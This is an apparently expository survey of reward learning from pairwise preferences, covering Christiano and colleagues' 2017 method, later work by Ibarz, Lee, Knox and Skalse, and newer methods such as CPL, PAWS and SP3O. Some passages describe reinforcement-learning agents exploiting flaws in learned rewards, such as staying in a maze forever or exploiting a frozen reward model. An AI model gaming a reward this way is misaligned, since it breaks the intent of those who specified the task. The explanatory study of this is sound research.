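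The sum gives every step the same weight. Christiano and colleagues interpret this as assuming that the rater is indifferent to when something happens within the clip, and say that discounting would also have been reasonable. The choice makes little difference for clips this short, because with a discount factor of 0.99, the last of 25 steps would still have 79% of the weight of the first. The fitting procedure assumes that people choose according to the formula, which is an empirical claim it does not test.

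### The loss

The reward model trains on the database *D* of labelled pairs (σ¹, σ², μ), where μ(1) and μ(2) are the shares of preference that the label assigns to each clip. Training minimises the cross-entropy,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu) \in D} \Big[\mu(1) \log \hat P + \mu(2) \log (1 - \hat P)\Big],$$

with natural logarithms. When the rater picks a clip, one of the two terms is zero, and the loss for that pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. As Lee and colleagues point out in B-Pref, this makes reward learning an ordinary problem of sorting examples into two classes.

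Suppose the model's rewards add up to 1.0 for clip 1 and 0.0 for clip 2, so that $\hat P$ = 0.731. The loss then depends on the answer as follows.

| Rater's answer | Loss | Push on each step of clip 1 | Push on each step of clip 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 is better | 0.313 | +0.269 | −0.269 |
| Clip 2 is better | 1.313 | −0.731 | +0.731 |
| Tie | 0.813 | −0.231 | +0.231 |

The last two columns give the direction and strength with which training changes the predicted rewards. They are the negative of the gradient, which is

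$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial \hat r^1_t} = \hat P - \mu(1), \qquad \frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial \hat r^2_t} = \mu(1) - \hat P.$$

An answer that contradicts the prediction produces nearly three times the push of one that confirms it. A tie pulls the two sums together.

The loss for a tie cannot fall below log 2, or 0.693, which it reaches when the model predicts equal reward sums. The minimum average loss therefore depends on the proportion of ties: if 60% of the labels are ties, it is 0.42. Ibarz and colleagues used this minimum to judge how well their reward models fitted synthetic labels on nine Atari games. The loss was fairly close to the minimum in Beamrider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but 50% to 100% above it in Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest.

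The worst fit by this measure was in the racing game Enduro, where the loss was more than four times the floor. Points accumulate with the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a point, and the program then labels one as better where a person would probably call them equal. The reward model never learned these fine distinctions, but it was useful despite its high loss. It learned to recognise important events such as crashes, its rewards correlated closely with the score, and the agent played well.

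### How a label on a clip becomes a reward for a step

The gradient with respect to the predicted reward is the same size for every step in a clip. If a Pong clip beats another because the agent scores a point in it, training pushes up the predicted reward equally for the scoring step and the 24 uneventful steps around it. The model can still learn which step mattered because the losing clip also contains uneventful steps, and training pushes their predicted reward down.

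Suppose a model stores one number for each kind of step, and all the numbers start at zero, so $\hat P$ = 0.5. The winning clip has 24 steps of ordinary rally and one scoring step, and the losing clip has 25 rally steps. Each step in the winning clip contributes +0.5 to the update of its number, and each step in the losing clip contributes −0.5. The contributions for rally steps add up to 24 × 0.5 − 25 × 0.5 = −0.5, while the scoring step gets +0.5. The rally steps in the two clips largely cancel, so the scoring step gets the credit for the win.

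A neural network uses the same weights to compute the reward for every step, rather than storing a separate number for each kind of step. Changing the reward for one frame therefore also changes it for frames that look similar, including those that no rater has seen. This leaves the timing of a reward only loosely determined. If the ball always passes the opponent's paddle a few frames before the point is scored, the model can assign the reward to either event and predict the same clip sums. Only clips that begin or end between the two events can distinguish between these options, and such clips are rare.

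### Allowing for random answers

The plain formula gives a very large loss to a label that contradicts a confident prediction. If the two sums differ by 10 and the rater picks the clip with the lower sum, the predicted probability of that choice was 0.000045 and the loss is 10. About 32 labels that agree with a predicted difference of 1 would together produce the same loss. A rater who hits the wrong arrow key could therefore have a large effect on the model.

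Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, whatever the clips show. Their reason is that people make mistakes at a constant rate, which doesn't shrink to zero even when one clip is obviously better. (Half of all random answers are right by luck, so the assumption amounts to 5% wrong labels.) In the notation of Ibarz and colleagues, who kept this correction, the probability that enters the loss is

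$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05.$$

The predicted probability always lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so the loss on any one label is at most about 3.0. When the predicted rewards differ by 10, a label that contradicts the prediction gives a loss of 3.0, instead of 10 without these limits.

The effect on the gradient is even larger. If *p* is the probability that the uncorrected formula gives to the clip the rater chose, the push on each step changes from 1 − *p* to

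$$\frac{0.9\,p\,(1-p)}{0.9\,p + 0.05}.$$

In the worked example, this reduces the push from a contrary label only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.61. The push is strongest, at about 0.63, when the model favours the rejected clip by about 1.5, and it fades as the difference grows. At a difference of 10 it is less than 0.001, compared with almost 1 under the plain formula, so the label is in effect discarded as a mistake.

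This protection also means that a rater's correct label is ignored when the model's confident prediction is wrong. Repeating the label doesn't help much, since each repetition has as little effect as the first. The correction has to come from other clips for which the model's predictions are less confident, or from keeping the predicted differences small in the first place.

### The two networks

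For the robots, the reward model is a small network that takes the numbers describing the body, along with the action, and passes them through two layers of 64 units each. The units are leaky ReLUs, which leave positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by 0.01. For the Hopper, which has eleven observations and three torques, the network has about 5,200 adjustable weights, which Christiano and colleagues fitted to around 700 labels.

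The Atari reward model takes the last four frames of the screen, scaled down to 84 × 84 pixels, the same input that the policy receives. Four convolutional layers process the images by sliding small filters across them. Each layer has 16 filters. From the first layer to the last, the filter sizes are 7 × 7, 5 × 5, 3 × 3 and 3 × 3, and the strides are 3, 2, 1 and 1. A layer of 64 units follows, then a single output, the reward. By a rough count, the network has at least 64,000 weights and is fitted to about 5,500 labels.

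Atari games display the score on the screen, and a network could learn to read the reward from it. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games. They also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues used the same network but left the agent's action out of its input, because including the action hadn't improved performance.

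### Learning from a few thousand labels

With many more weights than labels, a network can memorise the labels and still predict new ones badly. This is overfitting, and the training schedule invites it. The 2017 Atari model processes about one label for every ten steps the agent takes, or 5 million over a full run, so on average it sees each of the 5,500 labels about 900 times. Ibarz and colleagues first train on 500 initial pairs in 50,000 batches of 16, which means that the model sees each pair at least 1,600 times on average before the main loop begins. (In some of their runs, automatically generated labels enlarge this initial set and reduce the repetition.)

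To detect overfitting, Christiano and colleagues hold out 1/*e* of the labels (about 37%) and measure the loss on them, called the validation loss. If it is much higher than the training loss, the network has learned peculiarities of its training labels that don't carry over to new ones.

The main remedy is an ℓ₂ penalty, an extra term in the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. It favours small weights and therefore smoother functions of the input. The team adjusts its strength during training to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The lower limit is useful because a very small gap between the losses may mean that the penalty is too strong for the network to fit real patterns. Ibarz and colleagues start with a penalty coefficient of 0.0001 and change it by 0.1% per training step whenever the ratio leaves this range, so it can double in about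 700 steps.

In the Atari networks, dropout also prevents the model from relying on any one unit, and batch normalisation keeps the inputs to each layer on a steady scale.

Christiano and colleagues then average the outputs of the three reward models in their ensemble. They make each model's resample by drawing as many labels as there are in the database, with replacement, so it contains some labels several times and misses others. The chance that it misses a given label is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ for *n* labels, which is very close to 1/*e*, so the held-out labels are presumably those that the resample missed. With 700 labels, each model would train on about 440 different ones and use the other 260 for validation. The three networks fit different chance patterns in the data, and averaging reduces the effect of each. The team normalises each model's output before averaging so that a model with larger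 outputs doesn't dominate the average.

Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble but added two other safeguards. They added random noise to the input images, with an amplitude of a tenth of the range from black to white, and penalised the square of the predicted rewards, which keeps the outputs near zero unless the labels support other values. They had little success with several more ambitious ideas. Starting from layers already trained to recognise photographs brought slight gains on a few games. Sharing weights between the policy and the reward model, which both have to learn to interpret the game's images, made training unstable. A method for learning from unlabelled frames hardly reduced the number of labels needed.

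The training set also changes as the agent improves. In the 2017 Atari experiments, the reward model trains only on the most recent 3,000 labels, so that new ones carry enough weight once the total is large. Under the 2017 schedule of 500 initial labels and 5,000 more spread over 50 million steps, this buffer fills at around 12 million steps, after which each new label replaces an old one. By the end of the run, the model trains only on labels collected after about the first 8 million steps, and all the early clips of random play are gone. This works if the agent never returns to such behaviour, but if it does, the model could fail to assign it a low reward. Ibarz and colleagues kept every label and sampled from them uniformly.

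### A constant that cancels

Even unlimited labels, all consistent with the formula, would not fully determine the reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward function partially identifiable when other reward functions would generate exactly the same data, so no learning algorithm can tell them apart. This is harmless if all the candidates lead to the same optimal policies. For each kind of data, they therefore work out which changes to the reward leave the data unchanged, and whether those changes affect what the agent should do.

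The simplest change that doesn't affect how well the reward model fits the comparisons is adding a constant *c* to the reward of every step. If both clips have *k* steps, both sums rise by *kc* and their difference stays the same. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows when this matters. If all episodes have the same length, every return rises by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. But if the agent can influence the length, the constant can change which policy is best. Suppose every step in a maze gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the exit. Adding 2 to every step makes each reward +1, and the agent now does best by never leaving.

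Knox and colleagues met this problem on small grid worlds with episodes of variable length, where the standard method failed catastrophically unless they added a workaround. This happened with both human and synthetic labels. The 2017 experiments avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes. When a robot fell over, the episode continued with a penalty, and the Atari agents received no signal that a life or a game had ended. Christiano and colleagues say they did this because the end of an episode would have revealed something about the task, but Knox and colleagues suspect that the ambiguity is partly why the practice is common.

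Comparing clips with different numbers of steps would remove the ambiguity. If one clip runs for 25 steps and another reaches the end of the episode after 10, with every later step defined to have zero reward, the constant adds 25*c* to one sum and 10*c* to the other, so it no longer cancels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that, on all of its datasets, adding suitable pairs of clips to the training data mitigated the problem and more often produced reward functions that led to near-optimal behaviour.

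This also explains an apparent conflict with Skalse and colleagues, who prove that comparisons following the Bradley–Terry formula determine the reward of every transition that can occur in the environment, with no free constant. Their theorem allows comparisons between clips of any length, including between a one-step clip and an empty one. The empty clip has a sum of zero, so this comparison measures the reward of the single step directly, but no rater ever makes it. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when clips have a minimum and maximum length.

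Comparisons of complete episodes leave a different ambiguity. Potential shaping adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. When the discounted rewards are added up over an episode, the contributions of Φ at all intermediate states cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. If Φ is the same for every starting state, comparisons of complete episodes cannot reveal the change. A model trained on such comparisons of the backflip could place the reward at take-off or at landing. Potential shaping never affects which policies are optimal, so this ambiguity is harmless in principle. Comparisons of short clips can reveal it, because clips also begin and end in the middle of the movement.

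### A scale set by noise

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the best policy either, but it does change the predicted probabilities. The labels therefore contain some information about scale, though only relative to the amount of noise in the answers. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) states that multiplying the reward weights and the noise level by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale by setting the noise level to 1, so if one clip's reward is 1 higher than another's, a rater prefers it 73% of the time. Fitting the model to a more careful rater with the same goals would therefore give larger rewards.

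If the model also learns the noise level, the comparisons again don't determine the scale of the reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves this for a model that estimates a mean reward and a standard deviation for each item. It restores the scale by adding judgements of single items against two fixed reference points.

Error-free labels don't determine the scale of the rewards. Once the model ranks every labelled pair correctly, training can always reduce the loss by making all rewards larger. The loss per label is 0.313 for a reward difference of 1, 0.0067 for a difference of 5, and 0.00005 for a difference of 10. The correction for random answers slows this growth but doesn't stop it, because a larger difference still brings $\hat P_e$ closer to 0.95. Only the penalties and the limited training time keep the rewards from growing further. The synthetic labels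 in the 2017 experiments contained no errors, so one can infer little about the task from the size of the learned rewards in those runs. Christiano and colleagues accordingly call the scale arbitrary and normalise the reward model's output before the agent uses it.

In practice, a learned reward is unlikely to equal the true one. Ibarz and colleagues count a reward model as perfectly aligned if multiplying its rewards by a constant and adding another constant gives the true rewards.

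### Order without size

Not knowing the relative sizes of rewards can do harm, although not knowing their overall scale does not. Error-free labels reveal only the order of the clips, so a clip worth 11 is preferred to one worth 10 in the same way as a clip worth 100 would be. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble that wins or loses with equal probability. A loss costs 10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble is worth +0.5 on average, and the agent should take it. If a win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5, and the agent should refuse. In both cases an error-free rater ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so even infinitely many labels would not show which action is right.

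This problem can arise even without randomness. Suppose an agent can end an episode immediately for a penalty of 10, or take a three-step detour. The detour is better if the penalty for each step is 3, for a total of 9, but worse if it is 4, for a total of 12. A rater who compares two-step clips sees only part of the detour, with a penalty of 6 or 8, and prefers it to the immediate exit in both cases. Three-step clips would distinguish the two cases, but Knox and colleagues show that for every fixed clip length there is a task with a longer detour where the same problem occurs.

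Noisy answers can reveal more than error-free ones, because their frequency shows how much better one clip is as well as which one is better. If raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, a clip worth 11 beats a clip worth 10 in 73% of repeated comparisons, while a clip worth 100 practically always beats it. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise are less ambiguous than noiseless ones. In the gamble, noisy comparisons would distinguish a win worth 9 from one worth 11.

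Skalse and colleagues emphasise that the theorem assumes an infinite number of labels and exactly the right kind of noise. With real data, large differences quickly become hard to tell apart. A clip that is better by 5 loses about once in 150 comparisons, and one that is better by 10 loses about once in 22,000. A few thousand labels are too few to distinguish these rates, especially when 5% of the answers are mistakes. To learn large differences, the model needs clips of intermediate value or clips with different numbers of events. If a clip with one rescued diver beats a clip with two shot enemies and loses to one with five, then rescuing a diver is worth more than shooting two enemies and less than shooting five.

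### Which clips are connected

The rewards of two kinds of behaviour can also be compared only if a chain of comparisons links them. For a fixed set of items with one score each, *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical condition that the comparison graph must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other item. If no comparison links two groups of items, adding a constant to every score in one group does not change the fit. We can then rank the items within each group but cannot tell whether the best item in one is better than the worst in the other.

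A reward model reduces this difficulty but doesn't remove it. The network gives similar rewards to similar frames, which links clips that nobody compared. But in the procedure of Ibarz and colleagues, both clips in a query come from the same stretch of 100,000 agent steps, unless the pair includes a demonstration. A clip of the Hopper flailing in the first hour would never be paired with a clip of a clean backflip. The model would have to connect them through clips of the half-turns and bad landings in between, and there might be few of those if the agent improved abruptly.

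Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that how well the comparisons connect the items affects how many labels the model needs. They prove an upper bound on the error of the learned scores that shrinks as the comparisons become better connected. In an experiment with 16 artificial items and a small network, poor connection reliably predicted poor accuracy, but good connection did not guarantee good accuracy. Spacing the items' true scores evenly, without changing their order, also made the network's rankings more accurate, especially when there were few labels.

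Pukdee and colleagues also consider choices that don't follow the formula for any reward function. For example, a rater might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. They prove that with enough data, minimising the loss gives the Bradley–Terry model whose probabilities come closest to the actual frequencies of choice, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. In another artificial experiment, they distorted the choice probabilities so that no scores could match them. Going from 128 to about 131,000 labels cut the distance between the learned scores and those of the closest model from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 7 to under 3 without the distortion.

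More labels cannot remove that remaining error. The weighting also means that, if the formula is wrong, two teams with the same raters and unlimited labels can end up with different reward functions just because they chose different pairs to show them.

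## Training the agent on the predicted reward

Once the reward model can score every step, the agent can in principle be trained with any reinforcement learning algorithm that suits the task. However, the reward model keeps changing while the agent learns from it. For example, the first labels might train the model to reward tipping backwards, so the Hopper learns that leaning back from a standing position leads to a high return. Then crash landings start to appear in the clips, the rater marks them down, and the updated model gives much less reward to a lean that ends in a crash. The agent's estimate of the return from leaning back is now out of date, even though the environment's dynamics haven't changed.

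Researchers call a reward that changes during training non-stationary. Outdated rewards can remain in the agent's stored experience, if the algorithm keeps any, and their effects can persist in the weights of the networks that estimate returns. Training the reward model fully before training the agent would avoid this problem, but the agent can learn to exploit the mistakes of a reward model that is no longer updated. The alternative is to keep updating the reward model and train the agent with an algorithm that can handle the changes.

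### Learning from fresh behaviour

Christiano and colleagues chose two on-policy algorithms, which learn only from data generated by the current policy and then discard that data. Both are policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's weights directly to make actions with high returns more probable. Such methods had already worked with a changing reward in generative adversarial imitation learning, where the reward comes from a network that is still learning to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's.

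For Atari they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which runs 16 copies of the game at once. After five steps in each copy, it updates the policy from the 80 new steps and throws them away. Five steps are too few to show what an action leads to, so a second network, the critic, estimates the return from the point where they end. The estimated return from the first of the five steps is

$$\hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^4 \hat r_4 + \gamma^5 V(o_5),$$

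where *V* is the critic's estimate. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ⁵ is 0.95, so an outdated *V* still enters the sum almost in full. A2C is therefore not immune to a changing reward. But its critic only ever trains on freshly scored steps, so the influence of old rewards fades.

Christiano and colleagues trained the robots with trust region policy optimization (TRPO). TRPO collects a batch of behaviour, then searches for the policy change that most improves the expected return while limiting how far the action probabilities move in one update. This limit, the trust region, normally also keeps the policy from settling on one way of acting too early. The researchers found that the limit may not be enough when the reward changes, so they added an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of action random.

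Entropy measures how spread out the action probabilities are. For an agent with two actions, it is 0.69 if both are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%. In the second case, the agent tries its less favoured action only about once in a hundred steps, so if a new reward model gives that action a higher reward, the agent will be slow to find out. The bonus was 0.01 times the entropy on every robot task except Swimmer, where it was 0.001. The team changed no other setting of either algorithm from values known to work with ordinary rewards. The Atari agents kept A2C's usual bonus of 0.01. Their reward model had 200 passes of pretraining, so their first rewards were not arbitrary.

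### Keeping the rewards on one scale

The comparisons leave the scale of the rewards and an added constant largely undetermined, and the agent is sensitive to both. For example, the agent maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, so if all predicted rewards double, the bonus counts for half as much. Error-free labels keep increasing the scale of the predicted rewards, so without a correction the agent would explore less and less for reasons unrelated to the task.

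Christiano and colleagues therefore shift and rescale the predictions to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. They could have adjusted the learning rate and the entropy bonus instead, but the small value for Atari let them reuse the settings from training on the real game score. The value is plausible because in a game where the agent scores only one point every 400 steps, the true reward has a standard deviation of almost exactly 0.05.

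Ibarz and colleagues chose the same value by experiment and report that it was important for stable training. They recompute the normalisation over all the labelled clips every 100,000 steps. They also tried algorithms that learn the distribution of returns instead of the average, which should be less sensitive to the scale, but could not get them to train stably.

Subtracting the mean removes the constant from the predicted reward. In an episode that never ends, a constant *c* on every step adds *c*/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, or 100*c* with γ = 0.99. If the constant drifted by 0.05 from one version of the reward model to the next, the correct value of every state would change by 5, and the critic would have to relearn them all even though the best behaviour had stayed the same.

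### Reusing old behaviour

Throwing away experience after one update is wasteful. Off-policy algorithms store each step in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly, but that is where a changing reward does the most damage. Ibarz and colleagues trained their Atari agents with a version of deep Q-learning (DQN), in which a network estimates *Q*, the expected return of each action. It learns by moving its estimate for a stored step towards

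$$\hat r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o', a'),$$

the reward for that step plus the discounted value of the best action in the next observation *o*′. Their buffer holds the last million steps, and the algorithm draws 32 of them after every four new ones, so it uses each step about eight times on average. The reward model changes every 100,000 steps. A full buffer therefore contains behaviour from ten successive versions of the reward model, and if each step kept its original reward, the network would learn a mixture of all ten.

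To avoid this, Ibarz and colleagues don't store rewards at all:

1. The agent acts for 100,000 steps, and the buffer records its observations and actions.
2. Whenever the algorithm draws a batch from the buffer, the current reward model computes the rewards for that batch.
3. After the 100,000 steps, the annotator labels new clips, the reward model trains on them, and the cycle starts again.

The *Q* network still has the values it learned under the previous reward model, and further training has to correct them. The algorithm is also more likely to draw steps on which its last prediction error was large, and if a step has not been drawn recently, that error may date from an older reward model. An outdated error affects only how often the algorithm uses a step, not the reward it learns from.

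PEBBLE stores the predicted rewards but replaces them each time the reward model is refitted. It uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions that maximises reward and entropy together. In the locomotion tasks, Lee and colleagues pause training every 20,000 steps to collect labels and refit the reward model. They then use the new model to recompute every reward in the buffer before training continues. As long as the reward model stays fixed between label sessions, this gives the agent the same rewards as computing them for each batch. It also lets PEBBLE reuse the steps from its initial exploration phase, when the agent receives no task reward.

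Lee and colleagues tested relabelling on Quadruped, with 1,400 synthetic labels and ten runs. Relabelling significantly improved performance, and adding the exploration phase improved it further. They report the result as learning curves for a single task, so it is stronger evidence that relabelling helps than of the size of the benefit. Relabelling is now common practice. For example, *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) describes a DQN agent that learns from a language model's preferences and relabels its whole buffer after each reward model update.

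It is less clear that off-policy learning is better overall. PEBBLE outperformed an on-policy version of the 2017 method, which Lee and colleagues built with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor to TRPO. But the two systems also differed in how they chose queries and whether the agent explored first, and adding the exploration phase to the PPO version improved it on two of three locomotion tasks. The listed PPO settings also include an entropy bonus of zero, so the baseline lacked the one adjustment that the 2017 team had found necessary for a changing reward. This may have put it at a disadvantage.

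Ibarz and colleagues compared the scores their DQN agent got without demonstrations with the 2017 scores. They call the 2017 algorithm A3C, and A2C is the synchronous version of A3C.

| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | A3C, 3,300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 | 1,400 | 0 |
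| Pong | 19 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 5,800 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 800 |

Neither algorithm is consistently better, and on Q\*bert the order depends on the number of labels. The zero on Enduro probably has little to do with preferences, because A3C also struggles with the real score in that game, where random exploration rarely gets the car past another. The reward models were also trained slightly differently. The table does support the more modest conclusion of Ibarz and colleagues that reward learning works about equally well with two very different algorithms.

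### Clues in the environment

An agent that succeeds without seeing the true reward has not necessarily learned the task from preferences, because the environment may reveal the goal. Atari games, for example, show the score on screen, so Christiano and colleagues covered it. Ibarz and colleagues did the same, but in one version the blacked-out area in the human demonstrations was accidentally slightly misaligned with the one in the agent's own frames. The agents' scores dropped to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

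Episode endings are a less obvious clue about the task. In the standard Hopper task, the episode stops when the robot falls over. If an untrained reward model gives every step a reward of +1, the agent will learn to balance without any human labels. With the 2017 paper's discount factor of 0.995, staying upright forever gives a discounted return of 200, while falling after 20 steps gives about 19. If the model gives every step −1 instead, these returns become −200 and about −19, so the agent learns to fall as quickly as possible.

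Comparisons of equally long clips can't distinguish between two reward models that differ only by a constant. If falling ends the episode, however, that constant can determine whether the agent learns to stay upright. Setting the mean reward to zero fixes the constant, but not necessarily at the right value. An agent that behaves worse than average would then receive negative rewards, and could improve its return by ending the episode early.

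Christiano and colleagues removed this clue by replacing early endings with penalties, which the reward model has to learn from the labels. The Atari games still restart after the last life, but the agent treats the whole run as one continuous episode. When the labels are synthetic, the program that generates them subtracts a penalty at the end of each game, except in Pong.

This makes the test stricter, but it can also change the task. In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before it runs out of air. Ibarz and colleagues found that their agents never learned to surface, which limited their scores in every version of the experiment. An agent that stays down can shoot more enemies, and the points it earns outweigh the small penalty when the game ends. In the original game, an agent that ran out of air would also have lost all the points it could have scored afterwards.

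### Learning a policy without a reward model

Several recent methods avoid a changing reward by not learning a reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL; Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. CPL is related to direct preference optimisation, which does the same for language models.

CPL starts from a different assumption about raters. Instead of adding up the rewards in a clip, the rater judges how close its actions come to the best available ones. The measure for this is the optimal advantage *A*\*(*s*, *a*), the advantage of an action when the agent otherwise follows the optimal policy. A clip that moves towards a distant goal then beats one that moves away, even if neither earns any reward. (This is nearly the opposite of the 2017 instructions, which asked raters to ignore what a promising position might lead to.)

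The next step uses a result about agents that maximise reward plus α times entropy. Their optimal policy π\* satisfies

$$A^*(s, a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s),$$

so a network that outputs the policy also outputs the advantages, and there is no need to learn them separately. Each clip receives the score

$$S = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

and the predicted probability that the rater prefers clip 1 is the logistic function of *S*₁ − *S*₂. From there, the training is the same as for a reward model. Take two clips of a single step each, with α = 1. If the policy gives the action in the first clip a probability of 0.6 and the action in the second 0.2, the predicted probability of preferring the first is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If the rater does prefer it, training makes that action more probable and the other less so.

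The undetermined constant also disappears, because adding a constant to the logarithm of every action's probability would multiply all the probabilities by the same factor, and they would no longer add up to one. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy if it has unlimited labels from raters who behave as assumed.

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) was tested on simulated robot-arm tasks, where the policy worked from camera images and first learned to imitate a fixed set of recorded behaviour. CPL matched methods that used reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times as fast and needed a quarter of the parameters. With denser preference data, it did better on five of six tasks. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) combines CPL with labels from an AI model that can interpret images, so it needs neither a reward model nor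 a human rater.

CPL, however, has no reward model to score behaviour that no rater has seen, which is the main way the 2017 method reduces the need for labels. It learns only from the labelled clips. Hejna and colleagues point out that with a limited number of clips, many policies fit the labels equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data. They offer variants of the loss that discourage the policy from favouring such actions.

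Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that direct methods like CPL struggle when labels are scarce, but they also criticise the usual way of using a learned reward. The labels only constrain the total for a clip, but reinforcement learning asks the model about single steps, a use for which it was never trained. PAWS keeps a learned model, of advantages in this case, and uses only its totals. The policy learns to imitate the actions in a fixed set of clips, and every action in a clip τ has the weight

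$$\exp\!\big(A(\tau)/\lambda\big),$$

where *A*(τ) is the clip's total advantage. With λ = 1, a clip with a total of 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a total of 0. A large λ makes the policy copy everything, good and bad, while a small one leaves it with only a few clips to learn from.

PAWS consistently did better than existing methods on simulated locomotion and robot-arm tasks. A program with access to the true rewards or values supplied the labels. Because PAWS relies on totals, a clumsy action in a good clip gets as much weight as the good ones, so the method needs enough clips for such bad actions to average out.

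CPL and PAWS can work from recorded data alone. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, go back to an agent that learns from its own behaviour, but without a reward model or a critic. In each round:

1. The current policy produces several runs, which the algorithm cuts into clips and pairs at random.
2. Raters compare each pair many times, and the share *p* that prefers the first clip gives an estimate of how much better it is, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If 35 of 50 answers favour it, the estimate is 0.85.
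3. The policy update makes the actions in better clips more probable and those in worse clips less so, with a limit on the size of the change, as in PPO.

The step from votes to a difference is the Bradley–Terry formula in reverse. Assmus and colleagues assume that raters judge both the reward in a clip and where its last step is likely to lead if the agent carries on as it is. This creates a trade-off in the length of the clips. Suppose raters see *N* steps per round in clips of *L* steps, and misjudge the future by at most ν. Then, with probability 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

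$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu.$$

Longer clips mean fewer clips, so the first term grows. The second term shrinks because the rater's guess about the future counts for less. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of ν is 0.96 for clips of 5 steps and 0.61 for clips of 50. In 4,000 runs of the simulated robot HalfCheetah, the best clip length did increase with the number of steps shown.

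Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other methods that have no reward model, on the simulated robots Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, with 100 runs for each setting. With the longest episodes, SP3O beat all the other methods on every robot for at least one of the three clip lengths they tried. They left out robots whose episodes often end early. They did not compare SP3O with a method that learns a reward model, so the experiment cannot show whether doing without one is an advantage. The simulated rater also had more information than a person would, because its judgement included the rewards the agent earned after the clip.

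The method's main drawback is the number of labels it needs. Every pair received 50 answers, and each training run had 100 rounds. For episodes of 1,000 steps and clips of 50 steps, the published settings give 900 pairs per round and 4.5 million answers per run, compared with 700 for a robot in 2017. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs extensive feedback throughout training and is only suitable where feedback is easy to obtain. One remedy they propose is to train a model to predict the preferences, but they note that this could bring back problems similar to those of a reward model.

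## What the agents learned, and from how many labels

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on fifteen tasks that already had a reward function: eight with simulated robots and seven Atari games. For each task, they trained some agents on people's comparisons, some on synthetic labels and some on the true reward, then scored all of them by the true reward. Synthetic labels contain no mistakes, so the gap in scores between agents trained on them and agents trained on the true reward measures how much performance is lost by learning from a limited number of comparisons. The gap between agents trained on human labels and those trained on synthetic labels measures the effect of having people make the comparisons.

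Each learning curve for synthetic labels and the true reward is an average of five runs for the robots and three for the games. Each curve for human labels shows a single run.

### Simulated robots

The robot tasks range from balancing a pole on a moving cart, which is about as hard as the tasks in earlier work on preferences, to making the four-legged Ant run. Agents trained on synthetic labels received 350, 700 or 1,400 labels, and agents trained on human labels received 700. Each comparison uses two 1.5-second clips, so 700 comparisons cover at most 35 minutes of footage.

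With 700 labels, the agents did nearly as well on all eight tasks as agents trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable and their results varied more. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, a result Christiano and colleagues call surprising.

An agent trained on a learned reward can earn more of the true reward, which it never sees, if the learned reward is easier to learn from. Two reward functions may agree on which behaviour is best, but researchers call one better shaped if it also rewards the steps that lead there. Christiano and colleagues suggest that reward learning produces this shaping by itself, because the model gives positive reward to whatever is typically followed by high reward. In Pong, for example, a clip in which the agent scores will often also show it hitting the ball, so the model may come to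 reward the hit too. Matthew Rahtz, who rebuilt the system from the paper, writes in the notes to his code that a model trained on synthetic Pong labels seemed to give a small reward each time the agent hit the ball, although the game gives none. He based this on a graph of predicted rewards and did not test it.

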